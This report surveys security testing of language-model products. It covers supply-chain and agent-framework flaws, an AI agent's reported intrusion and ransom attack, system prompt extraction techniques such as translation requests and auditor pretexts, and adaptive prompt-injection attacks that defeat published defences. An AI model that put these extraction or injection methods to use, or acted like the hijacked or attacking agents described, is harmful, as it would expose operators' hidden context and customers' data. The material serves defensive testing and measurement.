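Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. LiteLLM also warns that anyone who installed the package as late as 16:00 may be affected. A company deciding whether to replace its keys should use the longest period.

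A prompt-based test would have missed the theft because the code could copy secrets without changing the assistant's replies. Reading LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub wouldn't have revealed it either, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI and the GitHub code remained clean. Testers need to check the versions installed on the server, including packages that other packages require. Customers using LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

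### Software that builds agents and runs models

Most known flaws in software built around language models are familiar to web testers. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, a 2026 study of 295 security advisories, found no kind of coding weakness specific to language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 occurrences, while command injection and unsafe deserialisation had 22 each. In unsafe deserialisation, a program rebuilds an object from untrusted data, which can run an attacker's code.

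Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, had a flaw familiar to web testers (CVE-2025-3248). An endpoint meant for checking code let anyone run Python on the server without logging in. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who used the flaw to collect keys for AI services and cloud accounts, copy Langflow's database and search the internal network. Clark, who works for the security company Sysdig, concluded that an AI agent had carried out the attack.

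The agent then attacked a separate production server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration entries and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom couldn't have recovered the data. Some details in Clark's report, including text planted for the attacker to read, suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy. If so, the first stage shows how such an attack works but isn't evidence that a real Langflow user suffered one. Clark doesn't know how the attacker got the production server's password.

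A prompt-based test would have missed the Langflow flaw because an attacker could send code directly to the endpoint without manipulating a model. A product would have been just as exposed even if its model had always followed its developer's instructions.

The programs that run the models need their own tests, particularly with several users sending requests at once. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) fuzzed two of them, vLLM and SGLang, by sending many automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed 10, and two received CVEs. Valid requests running at the same time could interfere with one another, slow the server or make it stop responding. Testing a chatbot with one message at a time is unlikely to trigger these failures, even if the messages are hostile.

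Old fixes also need checking. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) lists a 2026 flaw in llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer. The flaw bypassed the fix for an earlier one in the code that reads model files. A team whose inventory marked the earlier flaw as fixed would have been falsely reassured.

### Model providers that a tester can't inspect

Many products send their prompts to another company's servers. A tester can plant decoys in the prompts to find out who reads them there. From July to November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing unique fake passwords, keys or web addresses. Any later use of a decoy showed that someone had obtained the prompt. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the decoys exposed break-ins at three providers. Some services also ignored settings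 that told them not to keep data.

According to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), none of the three providers had known about the intruders. On 22 November OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three providers from its platform. It also removed 125 endpoints from its list for requests that require no data retention. Ordinary prompt-based tests would have missed the thefts, because a provider can answer a prompt normally while an intruder copies it, so the Dragos team had to watch for the decoys elsewhere.

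### AI agents that search for conventional flaws

CodeWall says that McKinsey's scanners missed the Lilli flaw for more than two years, and that the free scanner ZAP missed it too. Most testing tools vary the values in a request but not the field names. An AI agent can notice an odd error message, guess what caused it and design the next request to test that guess. Attackers can use this ability too. In the attack that Clark describes, the agent corrected a failed login in 31 seconds.

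CodeWall overstates how independently its agent worked. Its post says that the agent suggested McKinsey as a target, but Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for prominent organisations with public disclosure policies. CodeWall's *Research & News* reports a similar, later success at Boston Consulting Group, where an endpoint ran SQL without a login. These posts are advertisements as well as evidence, and in them CodeWall doesn't report how often the agent finds nothing or reports a flaw that isn't there.

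False alarms waste testers' time, and Dragos designed its AI flaw-finding system to reduce them. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* explains that the system first maps which components face the internet, what those components trust and which of them have access to something worth stealing. Some agents use the map to look for flaws, and others try to disprove each finding. The map shows the agents whether a dangerous database command is open to any stranger or sits behind three login checks, which would make it less urgent.

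## Testing whether hidden instructions can be extracted

An attacker who can read a product's database can copy its system prompts, as CodeWall's agent could have done at McKinsey. Anyone else has to get the model to reveal them in conversation, which researchers call system prompt extraction. A tester who tries this must then determine whether the text that comes back is the real prompt and, if so, whether its exposure matters.

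### Why a model can repeat its prompt

The developer's instructions are in the same token sequence as the customer's question, and the model can use them for every token it writes. Normal use also involves copying text from that sequence. For instance, the ticket assistant has to reproduce venue names and refund rules exactly.

Researchers partly understand how a model copies its system prompt. Attention runs in parallel units called heads. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. Once a reply contains the first few words of the system prompt, these heads make each following word of the prompt more likely. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) examined small models from five families that sometimes repeat a prompt without being asked. Switching off the heads that copied most strongly significantly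 reduced the repetition in all of them. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) had described similar attention links between a prompt and its repeated copy. The 2026 experiments concern accidental repetition, so they explain how a model can copy its prompt but not why a large commercial model does so when asked.

A model instructed never to reveal its prompt is still able to do so. The instruction is one more sentence in the model's input, and the output depends on both that sentence and the user's request.

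Some attackers ask the model directly for its hidden instructions. Others ask it to translate, summarize or reformat them, which disguises the request as a harmless writing task. An attacker may also claim to be an auditor, or start with innocent questions and gradually ask for more. Attackers can even avoid mentioning the prompt by collecting ordinary answers and having a second model infer what instructions would have produced them.

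### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Models can write convincing system prompts on request, so a reply that looks like one is weak evidence that the real one has leaked. A tester who works for the developer can check by planting a random code in a test copy of the prompt. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave a 16-character code to each of 363 models available through OpenRouter and told the models to protect it. They counted a leak only if the exact code appeared in a reply. Each character had 62 possible values, so the chance of guessing the code was about 1 in 5 × 10²⁸.

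An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, got the code from 296 models. Another 17 were unreachable or unsuitable for a text test. The remaining 50 never produced the code, including OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In roughly 2,700 conversations late in the campaign, the agent got the code from one more model. Newer models weren't always better at withholding the code, since GPT-5.4 produced it and the earlier GPT-5 never did.

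A single request for a translation into French was enough to extract the hidden instructions from 116 models. The agent tried French first and stopped testing a model once it succeeded, so this number isn't evidence that French works better than other languages.

Serpa and colleagues caution that a capture shows that a model followed a user's request over a system instruction at least once, but not how often it would do so again. A failed attempt shows even less, because an attacker might succeed with a technique the agent didn't try. The exact-match rule also misses partial or encoded leaks. The code had no meaning, so a model might treat a labelled password differently.

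When the tester has the real prompt, it is also possible to measure how much of it came back. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used a strict measure, which requires every sentence of the prompt to appear in the extracted text, and a looser one:

|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9

Here p is the real prompt, g is the guess, and LCS is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a prompt of 200 tokens, at least 180 must appear in the guess in the right order.

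An outsider can't compare an extracted prompt with the real one, so they have to check whether repeated extractions agree. Matching extractions are more likely to be real, because a model that invents a prompt should produce a different one each time. Zhang and colleagues sent each service up to 105 differently worded requests, starting a new conversation each time because a model may repeat an invented prompt it has already given. They then trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate, from the other extractions, how much of the real prompt each one contained. Its confident judgements were right more than 90% of the time for all but one of the models they checked.

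A published prompt may differ from the one in use, so a tester who compares an extracted prompt with a published one should record the date and version of both. Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt using several languages, and the results agreed with one another, but all of them lacked three sentences from the public version and had one extra. The researchers thought Anthropic might have updated the prompt after the public version appeared.

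### What coding agents recovered from commercial models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, handed the whole job to a coding agent. It had 28 techniques, half of them single messages and half multi-turn conversations. For each target model, it picked the technique s with the highest value of

r̄ₛ + √2 · √(ln N / nₛ)

where r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ is how often the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term is large for techniques the agent has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring. The agent had 20 attempts per model.

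In January 2026 the researchers ran it against 41 commercial models and reported success on every one. They counted an extraction as successful if its consistency score reached 0.7. This score averages the agreement between repeated runs of one technique and the agreement between different techniques. To measure agreement, a separate model converts each extracted text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and software computes the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing. With a threshold of 0.8, the success rate would have been 73.2%, and with 0.85 it would have been 46.3%.

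The 100% figure overstates what the agent recovered. Only Grok returned prompt text word for word. Zheng and colleagues class 68% of the extractions as weak paraphrases, containing a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest. Almost any assistant could write that about itself from its training alone. Some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt to extract, because a model reached through an API normally gets its system prompt from the caller.

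Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of these never named the right one with any technique the agent used. Checking whether runs agree can't detect an error that a model makes every time.

The evidence is stronger where the researchers had a real prompt for comparison. Their extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the prompt its developer, xAI, had published. For one part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the extraction scored 0.94 against text others had recovered by decompiling the software. An agent can evidently recover the substance of a real product's instructions without access to its code.

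Zheng and colleagues also tested defences on four models with known prompts. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average similarity from 0.719 to 0.676, and a detailed description of the attacks lowered it to 0.587. With Claude Opus 4.5, the plain instruction slightly raised the score. These results suggest that telling a model to keep its prompt secret offers little protection.

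### Longer prompts and agents

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested whether older attacks still work on the prompts that products now use. They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest described a persona in about 100 tokens, while some of the production prompts ran to 4,000 or more and combined tool definitions, step-by-step logic and safety rules. An older attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured. It recovered even less when the application returned only the final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool calls.

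Li and colleagues first needed a reliable way to measure how much of a hidden prompt an attack had recovered. One of their example prompts tells an agent to open a user's calendar and summarise the coming events. On a common word-overlap measure, a version that orders the agent to refuse these tasks scored 84 out of 100 because most of the words were the same, while a version that kept the meaning but changed the wording and format scored 27. The researchers therefore also listed the keywords that carry a prompt's structure, such as tool names and behavioural constraints, and counted how many an attack recovered.

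On the chatbot prompts, the best older attack recovered 20% of these keywords on average, while the researchers' attack, ExtraHerO, recovered 31%. ExtraHerO rebuilds the prompt one section at a time, using what it has already recovered to write the next question. It ends the search when the answers stop adding anything, and starts again from a different angle when they look invented.

Li and colleagues also attacked six agents that operate phones, web browsers or desktop computers. They put the attacker's questions on a web page and could see only what the agent typed in response. In 24 of 30 tests, the older attacks recovered no keywords. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the keywords, depending on the agent. An agent's prompt is therefore not necessarily safe just because a few well-known attacks fail to extract anything.

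All these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. The comparison between measures is more useful. In a further test, Li and colleagues added an instruction against disclosure. The share of keywords that ExtraHerO recovered fell from 49.9% to 14.6%, but overall similarity fell only from 81.4 to 72.6. *Just Ask* measured this kind of defence by similarity alone, so it may have underestimated the protection. However, Li and colleagues didn't adapt any of the attacks to the new instruction, as a real attacker would.

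Similarity scores can also be well above zero when an attack recovers almost nothing. One attack in the study recovered 0.3% of the keywords and still scored 41 out of 100 for similarity. Zheng and colleagues treat scores above 0.5 as a sign that substantial information still leaks, but such a score means little unless the tester knows what an unrelated prompt or a generic guess would score.

### What system prompts contain

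*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) combines four public collections into a set of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed. A simple classifier sorted each paragraph by purpose and assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures, 12% to formatting and style, and 5% to safety policy. These percentages are rough, because the classifier correctly labeled only 35 of 48 sample paragraphs.

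Anthropic publishes some of its prompts, so the researchers could check five of the leaks against them. The published versions averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. On average, 76% of the five-word sequences in a published prompt also appeared in its leaked counterpart. This overlap is good evidence that the shared part is real, but it can't confirm the other 17,000 or so words, most of which describe tools and procedures.

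An automated scan for secrets flagged four of the 407 files. When Patsakis and colleagues read them, they found instructions for handling credentials but no actual credentials. They also found that many vendors tell the model not to disclose its prompt, and point out that a collection made mostly of leaks gives little reason to trust such instructions. But the collection can't show how often these instructions work, because a prompt that never leaked wouldn't be in it.

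### What a leak is worth to an attacker

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* argues that the real risk comes from sensitive data the developer put in the prompt, or from security decisions the developer left to the model, rather than from disclosure of the prompt itself. How much a leak matters therefore depends on which text got out.

| Hidden text | What an attacker gains | What the developer should do |
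|---|---|---|
| Tone, layout, brand rules | Help in imitating the product | Usually nothing |
| Password or access key | Whatever the credential opens | Replace it and store the new one where the model can't read it |
| Tool names and parameters | A list of actions to aim an injection at | Limit what each tool can do |
| Limits and permissions | A target, if only the model enforces them | Enforce them in server code |

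One of OWASP's examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt includes a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the bank's server rejects larger transactions, a customer who learns the limit gains almost nothing. If only the chatbot applies the limit, the flaw is the missing server check, because a customer could get the chatbot to make a larger transaction without ever seeing the prompt. Testers who have extracted the prompt can look for this flaw by sending each request it forbids straight to the server.

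Tool descriptions are harder to judge. An agent needs them and they contain no secret in the usual sense, but an attacker can learn from them what to ask for. In one test, Li and colleagues found that adding the extracted prompt made an injection against a browser agent less successful. They then used a tool name from the same extraction to make the agent open a page of their choice.

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much a leaked prompt helps with later attacks. Against the chatbot, their injection succeeded 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and between 40.67% and 76.67% with one, depending on the extraction attack. But they worded the injection differently in the two conditions. Even the extraction that recovered almost none of the right keywords tripled the success rate, so the change in wording probably explains much of the increase. A fairer test would keep the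 wording fixed and compare the extracted prompt with an unrelated one of the same length.

### From System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure

On 3 August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the list replaces System Prompt Leakage with Hidden Context Exposure, a broader category that covers all hidden context and not only the system prompt. OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other risks worse, and its severity ranges from informational to critical. A leak is critical if it can lead to an attacker running code on the server or taking large amounts of data.

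In 2025, OWASP advised developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret. In the new edition, it extends this advice to the rest of the hidden context and tells developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable".

Testers also have more to check when hidden instructions include tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. The ticket assistant's system prompt may stay the same all day, but the policy text the assistant retrieves depends on the question, so a tester who asks only about concert times may never bring the refund rules into the context. Testers could put a different random code in each tool description and policy document to see which ones leak.

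### The case for keeping prompts confidential

Companies still have reasons to hide their prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that many products run on a publicly available model, which makes the prompt the most valuable part of the product, and that some marketplaces sell prompts. Even an imperfect copy can be useful to a competitor. ExtraHerO recovered the names of three tools used by a chatbot that manages warehouse stock, its rule for checking demand when fewer than ten units remain, and the order of its steps. Some extracted lines matched the original almost word for word, but the extracted text also listed duties that weren't in the original.

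Secrecy also makes an attacker's reconnaissance slower and easier to notice. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a monitor that looks for related requests within a session. It checks each message on its own, then links it to the most similar earlier message if the two are close enough. A classifier examines any group of messages that has become unusually similar. In tests with multi-turn conversations, the monitor caught every attack and wrongly flagged between 1.34% and 3.42% of harmless queries. At the upper rate, a shop receiving 10,000 ordinary messages a day would block about 340.

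Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who spread their requests over several accounts or separate sessions. But the method Zhang and colleagues used in 2023 already starts a new conversation for every request. Most of the successful techniques in the OpenRouter study needed only one message, so the monitor would have had to rely on its check of that message, without any history.

Filters on the model's replies have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested one that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive tokens with the prompt, and it completely stopped their original attack on three models. They then asked models to disguise the text in ways a program could reverse. With the largest model in that test, Llama-2-chat-70B, they recovered between 68% and 80% of the prompts despite the filter.

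OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a product's restrictions just by using it. Keeping a prompt secret is still worth some effort if it has commercial value, especially since the newest models resisted thousands of attempts to extract a planted code. But the safety of customers' data and money shouldn't depend on that secrecy. To check whether it does, a developer can give the tester the complete hidden context on the first day. If reading it lets the tester open another customer's order, the order system needs an ownership check, however well the model keeps its prompt secret.

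## Testing resistance to prompt injection

To find out whether a concert review can hijack the ticket assistant, a tester has to plant a hostile review and watch what the assistant does. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the assistant is safe, since the same text may work next time and a real attacker can keep rewriting it. The tester should therefore choose the attacker's goal and define success before starting. The tests should use attacks that adapt to the product's defences, repeat them, and report how the success rate changes with the number of attempts.

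### The attacker's goal and channel

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two tasks in each test. The user task is what an innocent user wants, such as the price of a ticket. The injection task is what the attacker wants, such as making the assistant fetch an address on the shop's administrative interface. The attacker's goal has to be this specific because a tester can't count successes against a vague one like "make the assistant misbehave". A good way to find goals is to go through the product's list of tools and ask which call to each one would do the most harm to the shop or a customer.

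The tester then decides where the attacker can write. In *PIPETTE*, the attacker can change what the assistant's tools return, but not the system prompt, the user's request, the assistant's earlier actions or the model itself. For the ticket assistant, this means the attacker can write only in the reviews. An email assistant that also opens web pages has at least two channels, emails and web pages, and needs tests of both, since a filter on incoming email may not check web pages.

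The safest assumption is that the attacker knows how the defences work and can see the results of each attempt. Even someone who attacks only by posting reviews can open a customer account, ask about the concert and see how the assistant reacts.

### What counts as success

For each run, let A be 1 if the assistant carries out the injection task and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be 1 if it completes the user task. The average of A over all runs is the attack success rate, and the average of U is called utility under attack. A run goes well only if

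U × (1 − A) = 1

which means that the customer gets an answer and the attacker gets nothing.

Testers need to measure both how often attacks succeed and how often the assistant still completes the user's task under attack. An assistant that stops working whenever it reads a suspicious review has an attack success rate of zero, but anyone who can post a review can shut it down. He et al. also measure how many tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking. In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to respond to data containing an attack the same way it had responded to the clean version. The strongest of three attacks then succeeded 15% of the time, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. Some of that resistance may come from the model being less capable, because a model that can't finish the user's task may not be able to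 finish the attacker's either.

When the attacker's goal is a tool call, ordinary software can check whether the attack succeeded by searching the server's log for the forbidden request. Success is harder to judge when the goal involves only text. If a hidden line in a CV is meant to raise the candidate's score, the tester needs to know what score the same CV gets without that line.

The tester should also write down what the assistant ought to do. "Ignore all instructions in retrieved text" is a poor rule for a product whose users ask it to follow the steps on a wiki page. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) lists a description of the intended behaviour in its checklist for people who build injection benchmarks.

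### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The easiest test is to replay a fixed list of known attacks, but the results can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to defeat each one. Most of the defences were published with reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

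Their automated attacks work in a loop. In the search version, a language model proposes hostile texts, software scores how close each one comes to the goal, and the model rewrites the better ones for the next round. Another version uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model's weights to make texts like the successful ones more likely. The researchers also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants.

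Ten of the defences deal mainly with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks. The table covers nine of those ten. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the table shouldn't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the context with special tokens | Above 95% |
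| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in a separate data input | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer replies that serve the user | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier looks for hostile text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier looks for hostile text | 71% |
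| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

AgentDojo is a public benchmark of simulated tasks for agents. Its fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign only 2% of the time, and the rate for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching was as low as 1%. A product team that tested only with these attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved.

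The Spotlighting result applies mainly to delimiter tokens, the version that Hines and colleagues advise against, so it is weaker evidence against datamarking and encoding.

He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adaptive attacker. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it, while an iterative-adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing the result of each attempt. The defence MELON runs the assistant normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears both times, it must have come from the retrieved text, so MELON raises an alarm. Repeated revision alone beat MELON 76% of the time, because some texts happened to work only in the first run. An attacker who had read about MELON could write an instruction that switched itself off during summarising,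 which raised the rate to 95%. A test should preferably use both kinds of adaptation, and its report should state which the attacker used.

Human testers are still worth including. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest's participants collectively broke all of them. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. The comparison is between hundreds of people and one program, so it isn't evidence that a typical tester would beat the program.

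Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. They warn against relying on a model to grade the results, since a program that searches for high-scoring attacks may find ones that fool the grader without hijacking the product.

The researchers also gave their attackers advantages that some real attackers lack. Those attacking detectors could see the detector's confidence score, and none of the attackers had a tight limit on computing power. The researchers were testing whether each defence could be broken at all. A company also needs to know how many attempts that takes, because it can limit how many reviews one account may post.

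### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 10 attempts has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance is 63%. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps if posting each review takes effort, but only a little if a script can post them.

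Zero successes don't show that p is zero. To find out how large p could still be, the tester solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of failed trials. The solution is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result like this one would happen less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. A hundred failed attacks leave a bound of about 3%, and it takes about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

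Together, the two formulas imply that a product could withstand 300 independent attacks and still have an attack success rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts will probably get through at least once.

### When attempts aren't independent

Real attempts are rarely independent, so an estimate that assumes independence can be too high or too low. It can be too high because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts per scenario would break only 43% of the scenarios, instead of the 63% expected if every attempt had a 1% chance of success.

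Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded less often than they would have if the attempts were independent. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost always succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%. For the older Opus 4.5, the measured rate after 100 attempts was 63%, compared with the 99% expected if they were independent.

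An attacker who learns from failure is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. For example, an attacker might fail 50 times while working out which words the filter blocks, and then succeed on 10% of attempts. A test that stopped after 50 attempts would find no successful attacks, but the attacker would almost certainly succeed within the next 50.

A third error is counting near-copies as separate tests. A hundred rewordings of the same trick may provide little more information than one, so dividing 3 by 100 can give an upper bound on the attack success rate that is far too low.

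Testers can avoid much of this by counting scenarios as well as attempts. Say a team tries 20 scenarios a hundred times each and no attack works. Dividing 3 by 2,000 attempts suggests an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate per attempt. But for the chance that a new scenario of the same kind would be broken within a hundred attempts, the team has only 20 trials, and the upper bound is about 14%. A useful report therefore gives the number of scenarios and the directly measured share that attackers had broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

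### Published figures for current models

AI companies publish some results from prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic, for example, divides its tests into an outside benchmark for tool use, a live bug bounty that pays outsiders for successful attacks, and separate tests of coding and computer use.

Several of the figures below come from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder reports its results for four Claude models, and Digital Applied (2026) gives the coding results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from Anthropic's system card.

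| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
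| Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds would be 2.3%, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5 has solved prompt injection in browsers, as The Decoder's headline suggested it might have. The scenarios aren't a random sample, because attackers will look for situations that the testers didn't think of. Still, the drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on the same Gray Swan test is good evidence of progress.

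Anthropic has released newer models than these. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the 5.2 card, shows that it also has a section on prompt injection. Anyone deploying either model should use the figures for that version.

The evidence on OpenAI and Google is older or less specific. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that some safety results, including resistance to injection, got worse in Anthropic's new models, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines. For Google, the result of over 90% against Model Armor came from a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Neither result measures the companies' newest models. Buyers comparing suppliers should ask each one for attack success rates by task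 type and number of attempts, with and without safeguards.

### Why the figures can't be ranked together

In the table's coding results, the attack success rate was 0% for Opus 4.6 and 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8. It is more likely that the second test was harder than that Opus 4.6 was safer. VentureBeat describes the Opus 4.6 setting as a constrained coding environment, and the two percentages don't show whether the attackers were equally skilled or had the same goals.

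A model's resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on the kind of task. With the same number of attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0% in coding and 78.6% on a graphical interface, so a company that buys a model to operate web pages learns almost nothing from its coding score.

Even the order of models can change from one test to another, which a headline about "prompt injection resistance" can't show. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, but scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer use. Simula describes Mythos 5 and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections, and criticises Anthropic for reporting the decline quietly under a reassuring headline. Both descriptions could be accurate if Simula is comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, since the newer model improved on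 Gray Swan's benchmark but slipped on coding and computer use.

Tests also change over time. Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark, so its results can't simply be compared with older ones. A reported percentage may be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and these can differ greatly after 200 tries.

Test results can be fairly compared when only one thing differs between them. In the same setting, the safeguards around Opus 4.6 lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still far too high for an unattended agent with access to a bank account. The four Gray Swan results are also comparable in principle, but the gap between 2.0% and 2.6% could be chance, depending on how many scenarios the benchmark contains.

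### What common benchmarks leave untested

A test can adapt, repeat and count correctly and still try only a narrow range of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis illustrate the size of the problem with a text of 50 tokens. If each token can be any of 100,000, there are

100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

possible texts, so no tester can work through them. Nearly all are gibberish, and even texts that people write as attacks mostly fail. In two public contests, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal.

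Two researchers collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and built a classification called PIAtlas. It groups attacks only by the method used to get the model to comply, regardless of the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. It has six classes, and one attack can belong to several.

To compare benchmarks with the behaviour of real attackers, researchers used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences. The model's class labels closely matched those one researcher gave 300 of the records without seeing the model's choices.

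| What the attack changes | Example | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | A plain command, or an extra step in the user's task | 99% | 99% |
| The apparent source | Text formatted like a system message | 35% | 76% |
| How readable the text is | An encoded or translated command | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply | A claim to be the user's boss | 29% | 67% |
| The situation | A game or an imaginary world | 14% | 4% |
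| The form of the reply | A ban on refusing | 8% | 12% |

Disguised text makes up a twentieth of the benchmark attacks but more than two-thirds of the contest attacks, probably because contestants faced filters and writers of benchmark templates often did not. The contest sample includes failed submissions, so it shows what attackers tried rather than what worked, and it comes from a single contest about email. The difference is a reason to include disguised text in tests, but it doesn't establish that disguised text is the most dangerous kind of attack.

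The common benchmarks for agents are narrower still. ASB and InjecAgent cover two of the six classes. AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn cover four, omitting attacks based on an imaginary situation or a constraint on the reply. Meta SecAlign's score of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks therefore covers only four classes, and the benchmark has only 36 labelled templates. A larger benchmark isn't necessarily more varied, since ASB contributed 2,000 templates but covers only two classes.

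Damianakis and Psounis recommend that a benchmark include several different templates from every class, along with attacks from people who faced a live defence. They also want each benchmark to publish its share of attacks in each class. This would take little work and would let a buyer see which kinds of attack a low score covers.

Covering all six classes still wouldn't make a test complete. The researchers note that in many real incidents the delivery was decisive, such as hiding text in a web page's code or sending data out through an image link. A tester therefore has to combine classes with channels and goals. With three channels and four goals, the six classes give 72 combinations, even if each is tried only once. Few teams will test them all thoroughly, so *The Devil is in the Context* asks benchmark developers to report which combinations they cover and explain what they deliberately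 left out.

### More attacks, weaker training

Companies also train models on successful attacks, on the theory that a model shown more of them will resist more. A November 2026 result from the *PIPETTE* paper casts doubt on this. Agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

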